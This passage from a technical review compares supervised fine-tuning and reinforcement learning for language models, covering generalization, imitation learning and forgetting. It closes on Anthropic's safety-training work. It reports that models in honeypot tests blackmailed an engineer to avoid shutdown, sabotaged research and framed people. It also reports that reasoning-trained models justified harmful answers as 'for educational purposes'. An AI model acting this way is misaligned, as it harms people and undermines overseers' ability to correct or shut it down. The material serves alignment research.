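- different problems from the same broad family of algorithms;
- unrelated problems from the same source.

In one seed problem, for example, a girl crosses a two-row maze whose cells turn to lava and back. The same program solves the retold version, in which a maintenance trolley travels along two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen.

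SFT trained on reference solutions that included reasoning, and RL rewarded any program that passed all the tests. One method may simply have learned the seeds better than the other, so the researchers compared checkpoints with the same success rate on the seeds. They call this recall, but it means solving the problem again and doesn't require reproducing the stored text. They then measured how much of the available room for improvement each method had used:

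$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed. In C++ the untrained model succeeded 24% of the time and the RL model 54%, so RL gained 30 of a possible 76 points, or about 39%. The table gives success rates in percent at a recall near 0.6, with the normalized gains of reference SFT and RL in brackets.

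| Test | Before training | SFT on references | SFT on own correct solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, Python | 26 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Seeds, C++ | 24 | 41 (+21.9) | 40 | 54 (+39.0) |
| Retold problems | 29 | 31 (+3.0) | 34 | 38 (+13.6) |
| Same family | 24 | 19 (−7.1) | 29 | 33 (+12.3) |
| Unrelated | 22 | 22 (−0.5) | 31 | 35 (+16.8) |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reference solutions helped with C++, barely helped when the problem's story changed, and slightly hurt performance on other problems in the same family. Reinforcement learning (RL) helped in all three cases.

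SFT did lead RL at one point, in C++ at a recall near 0.4, where its normalized gain was 22.7% against RL's 12.4%. RL was ahead at the other distances. SFT reached that checkpoint after 100 steps. By step 1,900 its recall had risen from 42% to 69%, but its C++ score had risen only from 41% to 44%, and its score on retold problems was still 29%. Over a similar rise in recall, RL went from 34% to 63% in C++ and from 32% to 43% on retold problems. Nearly all of SFT's transfer had happened by the first checkpoint, and later training mostly improved performance on the seeds, which is ordinary overfitting.

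However, the lack of variety in the SFT data, rather than the form of the target, may explain the result. The dataset had 64 problems with one reference solution each, and the batch size was also 64, so each SFT step was a full pass through the data. SFT took 900 steps to reach a recall of 0.6, which means it trained on the same 64 texts about 900 times. RL needed 170 steps and used fresh attempts throughout. Matching recall makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but RL still trained on far more varied solutions.

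Zhang and colleagues also used a judge model to examine the failed programs. On the seeds, it found that the untrained model had chosen the wrong kind of algorithm in 116 failed attempts, compared with 62 after SFT and 44 after RL. On the retold problems, the counts were 177 before training, 172 after SFT and 125 after RL, so SFT's improvement in choosing an algorithm almost disappeared when the problems were reworded. Yet the reference solutions contained what the model needed. The untrained model solved 63% of the retold problems when the prompt included the matching seed and its solution.

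The third results column in the table helps show whether SFT's results depend on its loss or on who wrote the solutions. The untrained model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those that passed the tests, and SFT trained on them with the usual loss. This scored 31% on unrelated problems, much closer to RL's 35% than to reference SFT's 22%. In C++ it scored 40%, no better than reference SFT. Training on solutions by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the worst results, with 28% in C++ and 14% on unrelated problems. So SFT harmed performance on unrelated problems mostly because it used text the model hadn't written, while RL's advantage on close variants has some other cause, perhaps its constant supply of new attempts.

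Compile errors probably aren't the cause. Averaged over training, 17.6% of C++ programs failed to compile under SFT on the reference solutions, compared with 6.8% under SFT on the model's own solutions and 5.5% under RL. But models trained with either kind of SFT solved about the same number of C++ problems.

A reward doesn't guarantee wide transfer either. When the RL prompts included a hint about the algorithm, the model reached the same recall in 60 to 70 steps instead of 170. But its success rate was only 22% to 23% on same-family problems and 27% to 29% on unrelated ones, well below RL with the same reward and no hints. In another variant, the model wrote its own solutions and trained towards the probabilities it would have assigned if it could see the reference. It scored 40% on retold problems but 16% on unrelated ones, which was worse than before training.

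With 64 problems at each distance, a gap of five points is about three problems, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. The pattern for close variants is more robust, since RL kept its lead there with 256 seeds and with a Llama-based model. On the distant problems, however, the methods scored similarly in both tests. Quadrupling the number of seeds removed most of the far-transfer gap, which again suggests that using a very small set of texts partly caused it.

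### Longer training and better examples

SFT can also seem to generalize worse than it does if training stops too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics questions with long, verified solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on some tests of programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. People usually cite results like these as evidence that SFT fails to generalize. When training continued for eight passes, scores on several of the other tests fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level.

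Early in training, the responses became very long and explored one unproductive path after another. Later they grew shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have learned to match the examples' length before it learned to reason as they did.

In one comparison, repeated training on a small set of solutions worked better than a single pass over a larger set. The researchers kept the batch size and the number of training steps (640) fixed, and made either eight passes over about 2,500 examples or one pass over all 20,480. Eight passes scored 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight passes over the full set, with larger batches, did better still at 66.0% and 63.3%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers trained for 16 passes with a doubled learning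 rate that never decayed, and then even mathematics performance got worse. Eight passes over a few thousand long solutions evidently affect a model very differently from 900 passes over 64.

The choice of examples mattered as much as the length of training. The researchers compared four datasets of similar size:

- the long solutions described above;
- the same solutions with the exploratory thinking removed, which left a tidy worked answer;
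- human-written solutions to the same questions, often short or with missing steps;
- long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the 24 puzzle.

Scores for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent, were as follows. LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
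| Long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Thinking removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

All four used the ordinary SFT loss, yet one nearly halved the programming score and another raised it by almost 18 points. Someone who tested only the human-written solutions would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize, and several studies of SFT have used data of this kind. The researchers blame the data's poor quality, but the human-written solutions also differ from the tidy ones in author and style, so quality may not be the whole explanation.

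The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a game that teaches almost no mathematics but whose solutions are full of guesses, checks and changes of plan. Training on these solutions nearly tripled the AIME24 score, while training on tidy answers to real mathematics questions barely changed it. An exact text can therefore teach a general procedure if it shows the procedure being carried out.

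The model must also be strong enough to benefit. Among four Qwen3 models trained on the long solutions, the 14B model improved in every area tested, while the 1.7B model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. Its responses also stayed long, as if it had learned only how the examples looked. Size alone is not enough, since InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME24 after Countdown training.

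The models reasoned better but became less safe. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose substantially in all three models tested after training on the long solutions, and much less after training on the tidy versions. Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, use phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify helping, and then provide the harmful details. Such self-justification appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the tidy solutions and 67.3% after training on the long ones.

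Nothing in the mathematics data concerned harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to persist when they met an obstacle, and that they treated their own refusal as another obstacle. This is a hypothesis, but it rests on a good comparison, because the two datasets had the same questions and final solutions. If the hypothesis is right, the safety loss was also a case of generalization from exact texts.

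The same work also compares SFT directly with GRPO, using the same starting model, questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. But the SFT solutions came from a larger model that already reasoned well, whereas GRPO trained the model on solutions it generated itself. The result is therefore useful for choosing between the two methods when a good teacher is available, but it can't show which form of target is better.

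### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

Hou and colleagues found that RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on their twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. They tried to remove the advantage that RL gets from seeing more solutions by giving SFT as many rollouts as RL. The SFT solutions came from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the average on the twelve tasks when SFT had one correct solution per question and when it had as many rollouts as RL.

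| Source of the SFT texts | One per question | As many as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough solutions from the RL-trained model, SFT matched RL but did not clearly beat it. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the standard error on each score is about 0.4, so the difference could be due to chance. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the same mixture scored 41.3% and RL scored 42.5%. The best result on that model was 42.6%, from an even split.

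The source of the texts mattered even more than their quantity. SFT on about 14,500 texts from the RL-trained model worked better than SFT on about 138,000 from Qwen3-14B. This shows that the ordinary SFT loss can pass on most of what RL achieved, so copying exact texts doesn't always produce rote learning. RL was still necessary, because the good texts came from a model trained with it.

Part of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, the model scored 1.1%. A score so far below chance most likely means the model wrote its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. That would still be a failure to generalize, but a shallower one than failing to reason. MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+ account for about six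 of the nine points by which RL led this SFT run.

The SFT runs made a single pass over the data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, one pass over a stronger model's solutions was often too little to get past the early dip, so the weak results with Qwen3-14B might have improved with longer training. But the two studies' findings on repetition seem to conflict. Hou and colleagues found that three passes over 39,623 correct solutions did worse than one pass over the full set of 138,264 texts, using a similar amount of computation. Repeating only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the texts to make up the difference also did worse.

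These results probably differ because some of the texts were harder to learn than others. Long solutions from a stronger model are unfamiliar, so a model has to train on them several times before it can use them. Solutions from a closely related model are already familiar, so training on one again adds less than training on a new one.

### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues argue that the extra solutions contribute rare methods. They had a language model label the methods used in each solution, which gave 138 types, from completing the square to colouring arguments. A few were common and many were rare. Datasets with more solutions per question covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often, and more successfully, on questions outside mathematics.

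To test whether the coverage itself was responsible, the researchers built a dataset using only the common methods, which made up the top 80%. The model trained on it used a rare method 455 times on MMLU-Pro and answered correctly 40 times. A model trained on unfiltered solutions used one 550 times and answered correctly 108 times, so its success rate with rare methods was more than twice as high. This supports the explanation, although the counts depend on labels from a language model and don't show how much rare methods add to the overall score.

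The researchers also prove a version of the claim for a very small network in which each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to a different cue in the prompt. SFT generalizes to a test built around one of these answers if that answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data for its question. If the share is $1/K$ or less, accuracy on the test is at most one half. RL learns all $K$ answers equally well and always generalizes. But the proof assumes that RL averages exactly over every possible output and that the network starts with no preference among the correct answers. In practice, RL uses samples and tends to concentrate on answers that were already likely, so the theorem is better evidence of SFT's weakness than of RL's strength.

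### Why texts with wrong answers helped

The average on the twelve reasoning tasks was higher after training on the largest SFT dataset than after training on the 39,623 correct solutions alone, even though the largest dataset included about 98,000 texts with wrong answers.

Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong solutions contain correct intermediate steps. This is plausible because the final answer takes up only a few tokens of a long solution. A solution that has the right equations but an arithmetic error is still mostly a good example. The same would probably not hold for tasks where the fault runs through the whole text.

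The benefit might come from training on more questions. RL found a correct solution for only about 10,000 of the roughly 17,000 questions, so well over half of the wrong texts must come from questions it never solved. These texts gave the model examples of how to start on harder problems, and may also have contained methods that easier questions don't require. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit, since three passes over the correct solutions took almost as many updates and did worse.

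But harder questions alone didn't help. The earlier dataset with one correct solution per question included several thousand questions that RL had failed to solve in training, and SFT on it gave worse results on the twelve tasks than SFT on a smaller set without them. Its solutions to those questions came from as many as 128 attempts, so some may have been lucky or unusual, whereas a failed attempt is typical of what the model writes. SFT may benefit more from a typical attempt that fails than from an unusual one that succeeds, though no experiment here tests that directly.

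*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, attributes part of RL's advantage to the fact that it implicitly favours questions of medium difficulty, and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data by difficulty. GRPO favours these questions by design because it learns nothing from questions that the model always or never solves. Filtering by difficulty is almost the opposite of adding failed attempts at unsolved questions, so it is still unclear which SFT data is best.

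### Which factors each study controls

The table compares the studies on the four factors that usually change along with the form of the target.

| Study | Author of the text | Variety | Reasoning | Amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Not controlled | One fixed rule in training | No long reasoning in SFT | Equal compute, but RL also received verifier messages |
| Lin and colleagues | Not controlled | Prompts varied on purpose within SFT | Varied within SFT, but the author changed too | Not controlled |
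| Zhang and colleagues | Varied on purpose within SFT | Same 64 problems, but RL saw far more solutions | Present in both | Not controlled; recall matched instead |
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Same with and without reasoning; different for GRPO | Same questions | Varied on purpose within SFT | Equal number of updates for SFT and GRPO |
| Hou and colleagues | Varied on purpose within SFT | Number of rollouts matched to RL | Present in both | Similar compute, but SFT learns from every token |

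No study holds all four fixed. Zhang and colleagues came closest by comparing RL with SFT on the model's own correct solutions. The problems were the same, and in both methods the solutions included reasoning and originally came from the same model. RL still led by 14 points in C++, but by only 4 points on retold, same-family and unrelated problems. However, SFT reused a fixed set of solutions, while the model kept writing new ones during RL. Hou and colleagues matched the number of solutions and the gap closed, but their SFT texts came from a model that had already finished RL. An experiment could combine these designs by saving every attempt the model makes during RL and running SFT on the correct ones in the same order.

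## Imitation learning and whose text the model learns from

In several of the comparisons above, the source of the solutions mattered more than the loss. Robotics researchers met a similar problem long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In imitation learning, a model learns to perform a task the way an expert does. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the model to predict the action the expert took in each recorded situation. SFT is behavioural cloning applied to text. The situation, or state, is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token.

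### How small errors compound

During training, the learner sees only states that the expert reached, but once it acts alone, its own actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra loss relative to the expert can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, and a mistake can add up to $T$ to the total loss, so the learner's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

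For example, suppose an expert driver always keeps to the middle of the road. The learner copies this well but has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step. No demonstration shows how to get back, so it stays off the road for the rest of the drive. The expected number of bad steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big).$$

The table compares this with a learner that loses only the step on which it slips.

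| Length of drive | Bad steps if each slip costs one step | Bad steps if the learner never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Lengthening the drive from 10 steps to 100 raises the loss about 70-fold. The growth slows after that because the learner can't lose more steps than the drive contains.

Errors in text can persist in a similar way. If a model must write 0 and 1 alternately but looks only at its previous symbol, one slip puts every later symbol out of step until another slip cancels it. With a 1% chance of a slip at each symbol, about 29 symbols in a sequence of 100 are wrong on average.

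### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's runs and then performs the task itself. The expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner then trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

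With enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the best available learner achieves in the states collected during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can always steer back onto the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If a single wrong action is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

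Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space. Behavioural cloning didn't improve with more laps from a human driver, because most laps were alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the player learned to get out of them.

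The gain was smaller when the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue. Cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes couldn't affect.

All these targets were exact: one joystick position, one combination of buttons or one letter. DAgger kept the same expert and changed only the states in which the expert gave answers, so exact targets alone can't explain why cloning failed.

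### When the length penalty disappears

The quadratic bound became a standard reason to distrust behavioural cloning on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty can disappear when training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Suppose the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, and the learner trains on $n$ demonstrations from an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

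$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the learner could represent. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, $R$ is 1 however many steps the task has. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they visit the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement can add at most $R$ to the loss. In the driving example, the loss grew so fast because the error rate stayed at 1% per step as the drive got longer. The new bound instead limits the chance of any slip in the whole drive. If slips are spread evenly, a 63% chance of at least one slip means an error rate of 1% per step over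 100 steps but only 0.1% over 1,000. The lower rate is plausible because each 1,000-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples of the same skill.

This requires several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour. If even the best available learner errs at a fixed rate per step, the length penalty can return.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it needs separate rules for each step, a longer task gives it more to learn, and DAgger can help.
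- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert chooses randomly among actions and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. In the worst case, asking the expert for more labels doesn't help either.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500 and saw no significant increase in how far the learner fell short of the expert. But in a language task, where a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets from another of the same design, the learner did worse on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the task becoming harder, which gave the learner a more complex expert to copy.

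SFT on a stronger model's solutions probably breaks two of these conditions, because a small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's choices and the large model samples its text at random. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task to show why it can matter that an expert is hard to copy. The expert's first move is so complicated that copying it takes very many demonstrations, but the second move can correct any mistake in the first. Cloning must learn the difficult first move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the easy correction.

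A language model can't delete a token, but one that reasons before answering can still recover from a mistake, as a driver does, by writing that a step was wrong and trying another. The long Countdown solutions described earlier contain many such corrections, so SFT on them provides some of the recovery examples that DAgger gets from an expert. This may be partly why the solutions worked so well.

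### Learning the goal instead of the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, and the learner then trains on that reward with RL. Supporters of this approach argue that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour needed to reach it and stays valid when circumstances change. For example, to copy an expert in a maze, a learner must know the right turn at every junction, and those turns become useless if someone moves the walls. A reward need only favour paths that reach the exit without going through a wall, and RL can use the same reward to find a route through the new maze.

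Learning a reward from demonstrations and then training on it with RL can fail in several ways. If every demonstration maze has its exit in the top right corner, a reward for reaching that corner explains the expert's behaviour as well as a reward for reaching the exit, but it is wrong for a maze with its exit elsewhere. A learned reward can also give high scores to unfamiliar behaviour that the expert would reject, and RL tends to find such errors. RL may also need a huge number of attempts to find good behaviour. The reward may be as complicated as the behaviour, in which case learning the reward first doesn't simplify the problem.

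Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply the argument about simplicity to language models. They first prove that RL should often be unnecessary. If a reward model and a language model can express the same preferences, and both train perfectly on the same data, then fitting a reward model and running RL on it gives the same result as fitting the language model directly. Sampling from the model can't add information about what people want.

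They prove a related result for SFT. Suppose each update raises the probability of the reference and lowers that of a text the model has just written. In the simplest version of this method, the second part averages to zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The average update is still the ordinary SFT update. Fresh samples don't change it unless a reward or some other signal separates the good ones from the bad.

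In summarization experiments, training on fresh samples ranked by a reward model did better than training directly on the comparisons used to train that reward model. A judge model scored the difference at 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. Nearly tripling the training set with fresh samples for new prompts barely helped, so the amount of on-policy text doesn't seem to explain the difference.

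Swamy and colleagues suggest that RL helps when checking an answer is easier than generating one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognizing a good summary, and RL then has to search only the behaviours that are best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search all behaviours. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the summarizer.

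If they are right, the advantage of fresh samples should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. They first tested this with two-word summaries, where the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. To predict this score perfectly, a reward model would have to encode the reference, and a model that encoded the reference could write it out. Fresh samples gave no advantage in this test. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

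The ROUGE-L result suggests that RL can lose its advantage when the reward measures closeness to one stored text. But the evidence comes from a single summarization task, and two-word summaries may have left less to improve.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

On-policy text can affect what the model forgets, even if it adds no information about the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and RL. The SFT solutions for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

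The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after mathematics training. SFT on chemistry showed the same basic trade-off in larger models, at 7B and 14B parameters.

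KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In the small image classifier described earlier, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs. Measures of how far the model's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%. This is useful because a developer can measure the divergence without testing every old ability.

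To find out what keeps RL close to the starting model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Method | Text comes from | Also uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
| Simplified RL | Current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference method | Other models | Yes | High |

Forgetting depended on where the training text came from, and using wrong answers made little difference to it. The simplified RL method samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and runs SFT on the rest. Each update therefore raises the probability of exact texts, yet the model forgets about as little as under GRPO.

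Chen and colleagues also compared the methods, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks, instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then tested it on the other two as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had been filtered for correctness. The comparison included REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't score rollouts relative to one another.

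The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
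| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT learned the most on IFEval but forgot the most in every setting. REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's relative scoring isn't what protects old abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval.

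Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown. With RL instead, it was 42.0%. The zero suggests that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies, which could be a change in how it responds more than a loss of knowledge.

KL divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the relationship, because Countdown produced far larger divergences than MMLU. But there were exceptions even within one task. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a smaller divergence than SFT on the 70B model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). KL divergence therefore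 seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting but not a full explanation of it.

### Why a model's old answers weren't enough

SFT can cause severe forgetting even when the model itself, rather than another author, wrote the training answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two passes. After this training on MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 11.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.5 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even after ten passes.

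The same procedure worked much better when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. On IFEval and MMLU, Qwen models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with SFT on the 70B model's answers, or more accurate, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on text that a model had produced during GRPO training, which is close to the experiment proposed at the end of the previous section. This led to slightly smaller gains than GRPO and slightly more forgetting.

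In the Canberra example, SFT on a model's own correct answers ended close to the starting model, but that example assumed that the references reproduced the full spread of correct answers. The old answers fail because they include at most five long responses per prompt, so the loss is lowest when the model gives all its probability to those few strings. That is a large change from the starting model, even though it wrote every one of them, and each further pass pushes the model the same way. New samples prevent this because no string remains a target for long.

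Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, though they didn't test it. After IFEval training, Llama-3.2-1B's KL divergence from the starting model was 52.4 with SFT on its own old answers and 2.6 with GRPO. Old answers also can't include the new mistakes a model makes as it changes, which is the problem DAgger addresses.

### A teacher that grades the student's text

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades every token of the student's own text, is close to DAgger for language models. A common objective is to minimize the reverse KL divergence from the teacher,

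$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

If the student makes an arithmetic slip, the teacher can assign high probability to text that corrects it. The student can't learn this correction from a stored solution that doesn't contain the slip. The teacher can also assign probability to several continuations, so the student needn't match one exact text. But the teacher must be available throughout training, and its probabilities may be unreliable when the student has written something the teacher never would.

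However, on-policy text doesn't guarantee broad transfer. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, a model got worse at unrelated problems when it acted as its own teacher, grading its text with access to the reference solution. This may be because a teacher with access to the solution favours steps that make sense only if you already know it.

Distillation can also work from stored text if the teacher is close to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In such cases, RL has already found a solution near the starting model, so SFT only has to copy it.

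### How much of the harm comes from off-policy text

The source and age of the training text explain most of the forgetting. SFT on fresh, correct samples largely avoids forgetting, even though it raises the probability of exact strings just as ordinary SFT does. Literal targets still cause harm because trainers usually store them and keep using them while the model changes.

The answer is less clear for performance on new problems. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, training on the model's own solutions removed most of SFT's disadvantage on unrelated problems, but not in C++, so off-policy text can't fully explain that disadvantage.

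Off-policy text is also sometimes necessary. A model that never succeeds at a task has no correct answers of its own to learn from, and some forgetting may be acceptable if the model gains a new ability. Staying close to the starting model preserves bad habits as well as good ones, so a developer who wants to remove a common form of misconduct has to move the model away from what it usually writes.

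## Teaching aligned conduct by showing actions or by giving reasons

Anthropic had to correct a common form of misconduct in its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* had reported harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A test like this, which gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave, is called a *honeypot evaluation*.

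In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, and many of those characters come from science fiction and behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

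### Declining with and without an explanation

The researchers first trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. They sampled responses from the model, used a judge model to discard those in which the assistant took the unethical option, and ran SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate across three honeypot evaluations (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL did even worse.

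They then added a passage to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, while the model wrote the responses, and removed it before training. The most effective passage described an assistant that opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to humans. The same filter then removed any transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining transcripts cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

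Two sample responses show what changed. Without the added passage, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It writes mostly about vessel safety and repair delays, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. With the passage, another assistant faces an unfair performance comparison. It writes that changing the data would falsify records, agrees that the comparison is flawed and decides to object through proper channels. Both assistants decline and give reasons, the first only briefly, so both datasets contain ethical reasoning but in different amounts. The reasoning appears in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.

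### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, which contained no honeypots, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

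To make this dataset, Claude first drafted prompts based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. It reviewed and improved these prompts, then answered each one with a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution. Finally, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

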